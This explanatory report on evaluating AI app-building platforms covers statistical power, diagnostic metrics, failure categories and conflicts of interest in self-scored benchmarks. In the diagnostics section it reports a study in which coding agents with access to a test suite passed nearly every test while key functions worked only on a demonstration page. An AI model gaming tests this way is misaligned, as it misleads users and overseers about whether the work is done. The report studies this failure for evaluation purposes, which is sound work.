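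When tasks are scored only as pass or fail, a comparison of two systems depends on the tasks where their results differ. In Liu and Han's study, two runs on the 45 hard tasks typically differed on about six. If one harness passed all six, the probability of a result at least that one-sided by chance would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3%. If it passed five of the six, the probability would be 22%. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

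### Three applications per platform

*SWE-WebDevBench* has 18 evaluation cells, one for each combination of six platforms and three domains, so each platform's score is based on three applications. If those applications' scores vary as much as GPT-5.3-Codex's did on Vibe Code Bench, where the standard deviation was 33 points, the standard error for one platform is 33/√3, or about 19 points. The standard error for the difference between two platforms, treated as independent, is about 27 points.

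The spread in this estimate comes from Vibe Code Bench, which uses a different scoring method. Its scores are often close to zero or full marks, and an average of many quality metrics may vary less. But even with half the spread, the standard error for one platform would be almost 10 points, so a ranking of the six platforms would be unreliable unless the gaps were large.

The results that all six platforms share are stronger evidence. It's unlikely, for example, that bad luck alone kept all six so far below the 90% security target. However, all six built applications in the same three domains, so adding more platforms wouldn't show whether the problem extends to other kinds of application. Saxena and colleagues present their findings as descriptive of the sample and call for larger studies to test whether they hold generally.

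### How many applications and how many builds

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the necessary number of runs in advance. For a comparison by application, a common approximation is

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two systems. With this many applications, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If s is 29 points, which corresponds to r = 0.6 for the March leaders, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 66 applications, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 264. For a general ranking, new applications are usually more valuable than repeated builds of the same ones, because they reduce both the luck of the build and the luck of which tasks the benchmark includes.

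The clinic wants only one application, so it should have each platform build that one several times. Suppose five builds give these invented results:

| | Workflows passed, out of 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 9, 7, 10, 8, 9 | 8.6 |
| Platform B | 6, 7, 5, 8, 6 | 6.4 |

The gap of 2.2 workflows has a standard error of 0.7, so A's lead is probably real. The gap is also smaller than the three workflows that separated the first two builds. If the clinic had run only one build each and had happened to get A's second and B's fourth, it would have concluded that B was better.

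## Using diagnostic metrics to find out why an application scored badly

In the invented example, platform B's five builds passed an average of 6.4 out of 12 workflows. The clinic can't tell from that average whether one correction would fix most of the failures or whether it should give up on B. Diagnostic metrics, like the 43 in *SWE-WebDevBench*, can help because they explain a score without counting towards it. One example is how often an agent opened its own application in a browser.

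### Why diagnostics stay out of the score

Agents that open their applications more often tend to build better ones. But if a benchmark gave points for opening the application, an agent could raise its score by opening the same page repeatedly without looking for faults, and the number of openings would no longer help explain a bad result.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, show how strongly agents respond to whatever defines success. They asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a library, a package of parts that other programs can reuse. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour on a demonstration page. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In another twelve runs, the agents could run the suite while they worked but saw only the tests' names and results.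 Eleven of these runs used the suite and passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of those eleven, at least one major function worked only on the demonstration page, because the library's version was missing or unused.

The agent running Claude also stopped writing its own tests when it had the suite, going from 10 or 11 test files in each run to none. Rewarding the number of tests wouldn't solve this, since an agent can write tests that pass no matter what the code does. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) reports that developers complain about AI-written tests that only "confirm your code does what it already does".

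Developers usually see a benchmark's diagnostics after the run, so an agent has less incentive to game them than to game a test suite it can consult. But a company that tunes its platform to raise a published score has the same incentive as an agent that can consult the tests.

### Reading a result in layers

The clinic can investigate a bad score with four questions, in this order:

1. Did the application start?
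2. Which workflows failed?
3. At which substep did each of them first fail?
4. What caused that failure?

An application that doesn't start scores zero, but the repair may be small. *UI2App* (2026) examined 101 failed builds out of 570. In 34.7% of the failures, the code used an icon that didn't exist in the icon library, and in 24.8% the model had overwritten the file that lists the application's dependencies. The first error in the start-up log often reveals such faults.

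If the application starts, the clinic can look for what the failed workflows have in common. If they all involve receptionists, for example, the likely problem is how the application handles roles. An average over tasks can hide an important failure. One application in *JoyFrontBench* (2026) had an average task score of 87.5% but still counted as a failure because it didn't complete its core workflow.

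The first failed substep is the most informative. In the clinic's ten-substep deposit workflow, a payment fault at substep 4 prevents the evaluator from properly testing the later substeps. Recording substeps 4 to 10 as seven failures would suggest seven faults, including missing protection against double bookings, which the evaluator never tested. The evaluator should record substep 4 as failed and label substeps 5 to 10 "not reached".

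The cause of a failure usually comes earlier in the run than the symptom. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analysed 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents and found that failures typically began early and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) therefore gives each failure one primary label, for the earliest mistake that the evidence supports, and secondary labels for later problems. One of its categories covers code that the real interface never uses, such as a correct booking function that isn't connected to the "Book" button.

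Records from the running application help separate causes that look identical on the screen. For example, when a patient can't log in, the records *TeleGen* (2026) collects can show whether the page sent the login request, whether the server's reply changed the session, and whether the patient's page then failed to appear.

AI can sort failures into categories, but a person should check its conclusions about causes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study of systems with several agents, in which the best automatic method identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Another method from that year reached 36.2%.

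### Zeros, full marks and the average

In March 2026, Tran and colleagues found that the five best models on Vibe Code Bench scored zero on 12.8% of their applications, while the five worst scored zero on 73.2%. Start-up failures account for 14.0 points of that 73.2%, so another 59.2% of their applications started but passed no workflows. Even the five best models earned full marks on only 8.8% of their applications.

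The researchers conclude that models improve mainly by producing fewer applications that score zero. Scores for the other applications also differed greatly between models, averaging about 64% for the best five and 35% for the worst five.

For many models, especially the best, the scores form two peaks, one near zero and one near full marks. An average then describes hardly any of the applications. Two invented agents, each with five applications, illustrate this:

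| | Application scores | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0, 5, 95, 100, 100 | 60 | 95 |
| Second agent | 54, 58, 60, 62, 66 | 60 | 60 |

None of the first agent's applications scored near 60. Its customers get either an almost finished application or a useless one, so a customer with a bad build might do best to start again. The second agent's customers all have repairs to make. The first agent's developers should check the two failed applications for a single fault that blocks everything, while the second agent's developers should look for features that are often missing. A benchmark should therefore publish a chart of application scores, or at least the shares of applications that got zero and full marks.

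### What the failure categories can show

Tran and colleagues' two largest categories of failure were missing features (46.7%) and authorization problems (20.4%), which are faults in sign-up, login or roles. These are shares of failed workflows, not of programming mistakes. One broken sign-up form can make every workflow in an application fail, so repairing authorization could raise the score more than its share of the mistakes suggests. Errors in data and back-end logic account for only 1.9% of failures, which is probably too low. A browser evaluator can't see the database, so an appointment that the server never saved may look like a missing feature.

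The mix of failures also varies between models. Authorization accounted for 30.3% of GPT-5.2-Codex's failures, and missing features for 58.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A newer comparison by Nukrai and colleagues suggests that the mix changes as models improve. Crashes and build errors caused only 2.2% of Claude Fable 5's failed tests, compared with 13.7% to 17.3% for three other Claude models. A larger share of Fable 5's failures involved wrong values or styling. Benchmark designers should revise their failure categories as the mix changes, because a "missing feature" category is little help when most failures are wrong totals.

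### Does testing its own work help an agent?

Across the sixteen models in Tran and colleagues' study, those that made more browser calls per application tended to score higher (r = 0.72). The correlation was the same after the researchers controlled for working time. The number of file edits had almost no relationship with the score (r = 0.09). Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the browser correlation is wide, from about 0.35 to 0.90.

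Browser calls are therefore a useful predictor, but the correlation doesn't show that more testing would raise a given model's score. Stronger models may both test more and write better code. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its finished program in every trial and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 80%, while GPT-5 did so in 53% and GPT-5-mini in 40%. Poor code can also reduce browser use, since an agent that can't get its application to start has little to look at. Three of the lower-scoring models on Vibe Code Bench also had no usable vision in the browser.

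Testing also helps only if the agent recognizes the faults it encounters. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find and fix bugs in 200 real web applications, telling them only which part of the application to examine. In one application, a shared board was missing from the recipient's sidebar. All four agents the researchers inspected reached the empty sidebar, but only two treated it as a bug. Across the study, agents that took more browser actions, or devoted a larger share of their work to them, did not consistently have higher pass rates.

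An agent's tests can also contain the same mistakes as its code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed programs for engineering calculations. In 71 of them, the program and the agent's own reference calculation relied on the same unchecked assumption or error.

Experiments that vary how much testing the same model does are better evidence. When Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to test in a browser, two models almost stopped doing so. In *WebGen-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025) added an automatic browser test to a website-building system that had previously received only error messages and screenshots. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to write more or fewer test files while fixing 500 bugs in Python projects.

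| Study and task | Model | Less testing | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, finding bugs | GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% | 42.0% |
| Yao and colleagues, finding bugs | GLM 5.3 | 31.5% | 43.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, building websites | DeepSeek-V3 | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, fixing bugs | GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, fixing bugs | Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.8% | 63.4% |

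GLM 5.3's gain of 12 points is probably real, but the other differences are small enough that chance could explain them. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same when it was instructed to write tests, even though it fixed 27 bugs it had previously missed, because it also missed 27 it had previously fixed. Only the website study involved building something new, and it used a model that is now old.

An experiment on whole applications could work like this:

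1. Choose one model and one harness, and write two sets of instructions. Both give the agent a browser, but only one tells it to try every requirement as a user before it submits. Vibe Code Bench's standard instructions already tell every model to test, so the other set has to leave that out.
2. Build every specification several times with each set, in random order and with the same limits on time and money.
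3. Count browser calls to confirm that the instruction changed the agent's behaviour.
4. Grade the applications without revealing which instructions the agent had, and compare the scores specification by specification.

A third set of instructions could ask the agent to spend the same effort rereading its code. If browser testing still did better, the gain would come from the testing and not just from extra work. This finding would apply to the model tested, and the results for GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna suggest that another model could respond quite differently.

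### Cost, time and the work left for people

Cost and time per build are useful diagnostics, but rewarding cheaper or faster builds could encourage an agent to submit unfinished work. The Vals AI leaderboard of 3 December 2026 lists cost, time and token use per build beside the score.

| Model | Score | Cost per build | Time per build | Tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.52% | $22.13 | 41 min | 35 |
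| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.49% | $35.77 | 96 min | 112 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 74.64% | $0.58 | 16 min | 44 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 74.05% | $41.40 | 70 min | 31 |
| Muse Ember | 63.96% | $0.05 | 3 min | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 19.42% | $4.70 | 84 min | 146 |

Qwen 4 Max cost about 71 times as much per build as the DeepSeek model and scored slightly lower. GLM 5.3 Flash used more tokens than any other model with a published figure, yet scored only 19.42%. High token use with a low score suggests that an agent kept repeating something that didn't work, which you can check in its log. When Vals AI inspected agents' logs by hand, it found weaker models wasting many turns on failed installations or on connecting the front end to the database. Others submitted broken work with plenty of turns left. A very short run can be a sign of this, but Muse Ember's result shows that a fast build isn't necessarily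 bad.

The leaderboard doesn't measure how much work is left for people after the build, and that work can easily cost more than the build itself. If an hour of the clinic's staff time costs $40 (an invented figure), the $21.55 difference in build cost between Claude Fable 5.2 and the DeepSeek model pays for about 32 minutes. The cheaper build would therefore cost more overall if it took the staff an extra hour to test.

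Much of that work may be finding faults rather than fixing them. When Yao and colleagues gave five agents a detailed description of each bug, every agent fixed at least 96% of them, compared with 35.0% to 51.5% when the agents were given only the name of the area to examine. The clinic should therefore record the time its staff spend testing and describing faults separately from the developer's repair time. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, notes that most research on agents' failures leaves out users' work correcting them.

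### From symptom to next check

Before looking for a fault in the code, someone at the clinic should repeat the failed substep by hand to rule out a grading error. If it fails again, the symptom suggests where to look:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The application doesn't open | A missing package or a wrong start-up setting | Read the first error in the start-up log |
| Every workflow fails at sign-up | The page can't reach the login service | See whether "Sign up" sends a request and what reply comes back |
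| Patients can book, but receptionists see an empty calendar | A missing role or an access rule that is too strict | Look up the receptionist's role and the booking in the database |
| "Book" does nothing | No connection between the button and the booking code | See whether pressing it sends a request |
| A confirmation appears, but the booking is gone after a reload | The application kept the booking only in the page's memory | Look for the booking in the database |
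| Only the workflows with deposits fail | A wrong payment key, or a payment that never updates the booking | Compare Stripe's test account with the booking's status |
| Reminders stop after the clinic adds a waiting list | The change broke existing code, which also raises the regression rate | Run the reminder check on the saved earlier version |

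## When the platform's developer does the scoring

If the clinic searches for a comparison of platforms A and B, it may find one that A's developer published. A benchmark is self-scored if the company that designed or graded it has a product in the ranking, or makes sales that depend on the result. This conflict of interest doesn't prove the result is wrong, but the clinic should find out what the company stood to gain and check the steps where that could have affected the score.

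### Who gains from the result

A company that ranks its own product has the most direct interest in the result, because it can advertise a first-place finish. A company that resells models, as Replit does, benefits from an accurate ranking when it chooses between them, but it also has to stay on good terms with its suppliers. The makers of a framework (ready-made code that programmers build applications on) benefit if AI appears to work well with it, whichever model wins. An evaluator with no product in the ranking may still sell tests or training data to the companies it ranks.

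### A ranking by a competitor

Nilesh Trivedi, one of the three people who wrote *SWE-WebDevBench*, has been co-founder and chief technology officer of the app-building platform QwikBuild since July 2025, according to the Stackforce profile *Nilesh Trivedi*. Trivedi has the same roles at Snow Mountain AI, whose public code account hosts the benchmark. The developers were open about this connection when they announced their work, and one of them described it online as a way to evaluate "platforms like ourselves" as well as Replit and Lovable.

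QwikBuild's advertising is less clear. The company claims to rank first overall and to capture 97.7% of requirements on the first attempt, compared with 57% for the next platform. It also claims to reach a production-ready application in 12 hours, compared with 26. It calls the benchmarks "independently scored", and its listings in two software directories, AlternativeTo's *Qwikbuild* and Capterra's *Qwikbuild Software Pricing, Alternatives & More 2026* (2026), use the phrase "independently benchmarked". QwikBuild's own technology chief helped write the benchmark, so most buyers wouldn't call it independent. Outsiders could still have done the grading, but neither the listings nor the paper's abstract names a grader.

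The abstract doesn't name the six platforms either, and the listings are inconsistent about whether QwikBuild is one of them. The company describes a comparison of six platforms in three business domains, which matches the paper's 18 combinations and suggests QwikBuild was among the six. The directory entries describe a comparison "against 6 platforms", which would make QwikBuild a seventh.

If QwikBuild was one of the six, it missed the benchmark's security target by at least 25 points despite placing first. That would matter to a buyer who reads in the same listing that the product has "enterprise security". If QwikBuild was a seventh platform, its first place doesn't come from the results in the abstract, and a buyer would need to know when and how the company added it.

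The advertised figures are also only two of 68 metrics. If all six platforms were equally good, each would still lead on about 11 by chance. The two gaps are large, but there were only three applications per platform, so one bad build could account for much of either gap.

A buyer also needs to know which plan the company tested. In June 2026, Capterra listed a $20 monthly plan with a build time of about ten minutes and only two roles, administrator and non-administrator. A $200 plan had build times of one to three hours, unlimited custom roles and protection against several common attacks. The clinic needs separate access for patients, doctors and receptionists, so it could learn little about the $20 plan from a result on the $200 one. QwikBuild's engineers also help customers with complicated integrations and deployment. The 12 hours may or may not include their work, which would matter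 a lot in a comparison with platforms that offer no such help.

The benchmark also suits QwikBuild's product. It grades how well a platform understands business requirements, and QwikBuild starts each build with an "AI product manager" that asks questions and writes a plan. A team that considers requirements the hardest part of software would naturally design both its product and its test around them, without meaning to favour itself. A company that cared most about quick prototypes would have written a different test and might have scored highest on it.

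### Ranking suppliers and promoting a framework

The ViBench paper by Zhong and colleagues has 20 authors, 19 of whom work at Replit or at Georgian, a Replit investor. Twelve are at Replit, including one who is also at Carnegie Mellon, and seven are at Georgian. The remaining author is at Carnegie Mellon alone. Georgian says the collaboration began to take shape in July 2025. Georgian joined a funding round of about $250 million in Replit that August and led a $400 million round in March 2026, which valued Replit at $9 billion. The firm also says the research helped lead to its role in the second round.

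However, ViBench ranks models, not platforms, so neither company appears in the ranking. Replit runs the benchmark about ten times a week to decide what to put into its product, and a biased ranking would lead it to choose worse models for its customers.

Replit has business relationships with the companies it ranks. According to Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), Replit's president, Catasta, presented ViBench at an event held by Anthropic, whose models led the ranking. Georgian also reports talks with Anthropic and Google about adopting the benchmark. None of this is evidence that anyone adjusted a score, and a rival model developer can rerun ViBench because it is open source.

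Using ViBench to compare Replit with Lovable would be the bigger problem. Replit uses the benchmark to improve its agent, and ten runs a week amount to about 500 a year. Even with perfect grading, Replit would have had far more practice on these tasks than Lovable, so a fair comparison would need new ones.

The web framework Ruby on Rails has a similar connection to a benchmark of coding agents. The Rails Foundation (2026), which promotes the framework, says that programmers had often praised how well Rails and AI work together and that its board agreed. It wanted more than anecdotes, so it paid Evil Martians, a software company, to test the agents. Evil Martians' *Rails Foundation* also describes the work as a commission. The foundation displays the ranking on its website, next to an argument that Rails and a coding agent let one person build a full product.

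This benchmark can help a Rails programmer choose a model, but it can't show that AI works better with Rails than with anything else, because every task uses Rails. The foundation's interest could affect the difficulty of the tasks, since easy tasks would make the framework look good whichever model came first. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports scores from 65% to 92% for twelve models on 21 small tasks in one application. These scores alone don't show whether Rails made the tasks easy or the benchmark's designers chose easy ones. Building the same 21 features in two frameworks would provide better evidence.

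### Evaluators who sell to the companies they rank

Vals AI has no model or app-building platform of its own in the ranking, but it licenses private test material to companies, so a developer whose model is ranked could also be a customer. Krishnan's account of Vibe Code Bench doesn't name Vals AI's customers. Krishnan invites anyone with a model, harness or application to submit it for evaluation, and anyone who could use the generated applications and records to get in touch.

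An evaluator paid by companies it ranks might hesitate to publish a result that would embarrass a large customer. But it also has a reputation to protect, since nobody would pay for scores that buyers didn't trust. Unequal access to practice tasks may be a more practical concern, because a developer that licenses them can tune its model on them, while a small competitor can't afford the licence. One sign of such tuning would be that the model's scores drop much more from the licensed tasks to the secret ones than the scores of models whose developers had no licence. Vals AI could publish which ranked companies pay it, and for what.

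The same question applies to AfterQuery, the company behind App-Bench. AfterQuery advertises annualized revenue of more than $100 million. The App-Bench ranking includes products from large AI developers, so readers should know whether any of those developers are AfterQuery customers.

Outsiders can't check whether a benchmark's tasks are fair if the evaluator hides them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines evaluators that hide some or all of their procedure, including companies such as Scale AI that keep their test data private. An evaluator can reduce the problem by letting an auditor who isn't paid by any ranked company inspect the tasks in confidence.

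### Where an interest can change the score

Suppose platform A's developer compares A with B. It can help A at every step without anyone being dishonest:

| Decision | How it could help A | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The developer takes them from its own customers' requests | A's lead shrinks on tasks that outsiders wrote |
| Wording and technology | The request includes login by text message, which A has built in | The specification contains the requirement |
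| Tuning | Engineers improve A by studying the tasks it failed | A does worse on new tasks of the same kind |
| Versions | A runs on its best plan and B on its cheapest | The dates, plans and settings show it, if published |
| Attempts | Staff notice that a build of A crashed and start it again | The logs contain more runs of A than of B |
| Grading | The grader knows where A puts its buttons | Grading errors favour A more often than B |
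| Weights and targets | The developer gives most weight to what it has always worked hardest on | Other reasonable weights produce a different winner |
| Publication | The developer publishes the comparison only if A does well | None, unless it announced the comparison in advance |

Tuning can favour some contestants even when the evaluator has no product in the ranking. Krishnan describes how Vals AI wrote the general instructions for Vibe Code Bench. The team ran several models on a few specifications, saw where they failed and revised the instructions until all the leading models could build a small test application. This was an attempt to be fair to every model, but the instructions wouldn't have been adapted to a later model with different weaknesses.

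Even independent researchers have difficulty choosing comparable versions of app-building platforms. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) tested Lovable, v0 and Replit, none of which publishes version numbers. The researchers instead reported generating the applications between 6 and 21 May 2026, and recorded any template dates and software versions they found in the results. A company comparing its own product with these tools would know exactly which version of its own product it had tested, but not which versions of the others. For those, it should publish at least the generation dates and any template dates and software versions it finds.

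The best evidence on extra attempts comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The site converts the votes into ratings with a statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, on the assumption that nobody has selected which results to include. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most.

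In the researchers' simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, rather than the 50% expected between equal models. The researchers also entered several variants on the live site and found that selective reporting raised scores there too, even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

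A reasonable defence of private testing is that, if the variants really differ, releasing the one users prefer gives them a better model. But some of the winner's score will be luck, and the site could remove that part by rating the released version only on new votes.

The same thing happens when a developer runs a coding benchmark repeatedly. Suppose platform A's score varies between complete runs with a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure). The best of five runs will be about 4.7 points above A's true average, and the best of ten about 6.2 points above it. If platform B gets only one run, A could rank first even if the two platforms are equally good.

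Agents on Rails handles early testing better. It ranked an unreleased model under the code name ox-alpha, which turned out to be GLM 5.3 Flash. The Rails Foundation reports that after the release, the testers repeated all 63 attempts under the real name, and the model again passed 52. This confirmed the earlier result on the publicly available version.

Selective publication can mislead readers even when every test is fair. If ten companies each compare their own platform with an equally good rival, about five will win by chance. If only the winners publish, readers will see five benchmarks, each won by the company that ran it. Checking each of those benchmarks would not reveal the problem, because the losing comparisons were never published.

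### Why developers' benchmarks are still useful

A platform's developer has information that outsiders lack. A university group couldn't have obtained the records behind ViBench's tasks without Replit's help. A developer also sees which failures make customers complain or give up, so it can test for problems that an outsider wouldn't think of.

Platform developers can also have the resources for more careful work. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects' code, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers decided what a fix needed before they would accept it. This is a good way to bring in outside judgment, although a Cognition researcher reviewed every task, so the company still had a part in the selection.

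A company that uses a benchmark to improve its own product has good reason to look for real faults. A test that passed broken applications would be useless to Replit's engineers. That incentive is strongest for internal results and weaker for those the company chooses to publish, so a benchmark that engineers run every week deserves more trust than one that first appeared in a marketing campaign.

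Some developers open their work to inspection more thoroughly than independent evaluators do. Kryukov and Petrov published all 792 runs from the first two rounds of Agents on Rails, including every command, code change and test result. These include 36 runs beyond the 756 by the twelve ranked models. Before publishing the files, they removed secret access keys because one model had printed the contents of its environment. They also ask readers to report any task "graded too kindly", and warn that the scores have about five points of noise.

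The Rails Foundation runs every model in the same harness with the same limits, and its hidden tests check what the code does, regardless of how the agent wrote it. The harness is open source, so a sceptic with access to the models can repeat the test. Vals AI, which has no competing product, keeps the test half of Vibe Code Bench private, so outsiders can't rerun its published ranking in the same way. A developer's conflict of interest can therefore be easier to deal with, if its records are open, than a neutral evaluator's closed records.

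### Regrading the same artifacts

The most useful check on a self-scored benchmark is often the cheapest one, which is to have outsiders grade the same artifacts again. Suppose that on its developer's grading, platform A leads B by 78% to 66%. The outsiders receive the finished applications and the original checks, but not the developer's verdicts or the names of the platforms. They find 72% for A and 68% for B. These figures are invented, as are the details below, in which each platform has 200 checks:

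| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the developer's grading | 156 | 132 |
| Developer passed it, outsiders failed it | 16 | 8 |
| Developer failed it, outsiders passed it | 4 | 12 |
| Passes on the outsiders' grading | 144 | 136 |

A's lead has fallen from 12 points to 4, so eight of the 12 points came from the grading. Six came from higher marks for A and two from lower marks for B.

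The agreement rate is 90% for both platforms, so it doesn't reveal this. But 16 of the 20 disagreements about A favoured A, while 12 of the 20 about B went against B. If disagreements were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen only about 1% of the time. However, several checks can depend on the same sign-in page or calendar, so the true probability is higher.

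The next step is to look at recordings of the 16 checks. The developer may have been right about some of them. Its staff know that A puts the "Cancel" button in a menu, and the outsiders may have given up before finding it. If so, both groups should agree on whether an ordinary user would find the button, then apply the same standard to B. If the recordings instead show that the developer passed bookings that never appeared in the receptionist's calendar, its grading was too lenient.

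The developer raised A's score and lowered B's. Favouritism would produce this change in the lead, although familiarity with A could too. Equal leniency towards both platforms would not, because it would raise both scores by similar amounts.

The remaining four-point lead isn't yet evidence that A is better. The outsiders regraded builds the developer had chosen to publish, on the developer's own tasks, so they couldn't tell whether it had picked favourable tasks, tuned A for them beforehand, given A extra attempts or used a weak version of B. Outsiders would have to rebuild the same specifications on both platforms to test for extra attempts and unequal versions. They would also need new specifications that A's developer had never seen, to test for task selection and tuning. If A led by about four points on the rebuilt old tasks but trailed B on the new ones, the likely explanation would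 be the choice of old tasks or A's tuning for them.

Outsiders can check the scoring without regrading everything. The clinic could ask a member of staff to repeat 50 randomly chosen checks for each platform. That would be too few to measure the lead accurately, but enough to reveal whether the developer had passed a lot of things that plainly didn't work.

### Remedies, starting with the most effective

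These remedies are in order of how much each one rules out:

| Remedy | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one's own product out of the ranking | Favouring that product at any step | Favouring a supplier or customer |
| Have outsiders rerun the builds and grade them | Extra attempts, unequal versions and biased grading | Choice of tasks and prior tuning |
| Use tasks from outsiders, kept secret until the runs | A favourable choice of tasks and prior tuning | Attempts, versions and grading |
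| Publish every artifact and record | Grading that nobody can check | Runs that the developer kept back |
| Grade without knowing which platform built what | Favouritism by the graders | Everything that happened before grading |
| Fix the weights before seeing results | Changing the weights to suit the results | Weights chosen to suit a product's known strengths |

A developer that leaves its own product out of its benchmark can't use the results to advertise it, and buyers don't get the result they may have wanted most. The developer could still publish its tasks and let an outside group add the product later. If a company insists on ranking itself, the next best remedy is for outsiders to rerun the benchmark, because they would control the accounts, the dates and the number of attempts. The rerun can be small. For *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, researchers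 gave each of three tools the same request three times, within the tools' free allowances, and kept all nine projects without correcting them.

Blind grading is hard because platforms leave recognizable marks in the applications they build. In that comparison, Lovable's projects came from a named template and v0's used a particular version of a front-end toolkit, so a grader who read the code could have identified the platform. Graders who use only the browser may still recognize a platform from its web address, logo or usual page style. Someone other than the graders should remove the address and logo before grading, and afterwards ask the graders to guess which platform made each application, since mostly correct guesses would show that the grading wasn't blind.

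Fixing the weights in advance takes no extra work, but it has the least effect, because a developer usually knows its product's strengths before the first run and can choose weights that favor them. It works better if outsiders choose the weights.

The clinic can combine outside tasks with an outside rerun by testing both platforms on a request of its own. Neither platform's developer has seen the request, and the clinic controls how many times each platform builds the application. A receptionist who doesn't know which platform built which application can then try to move an appointment in both.
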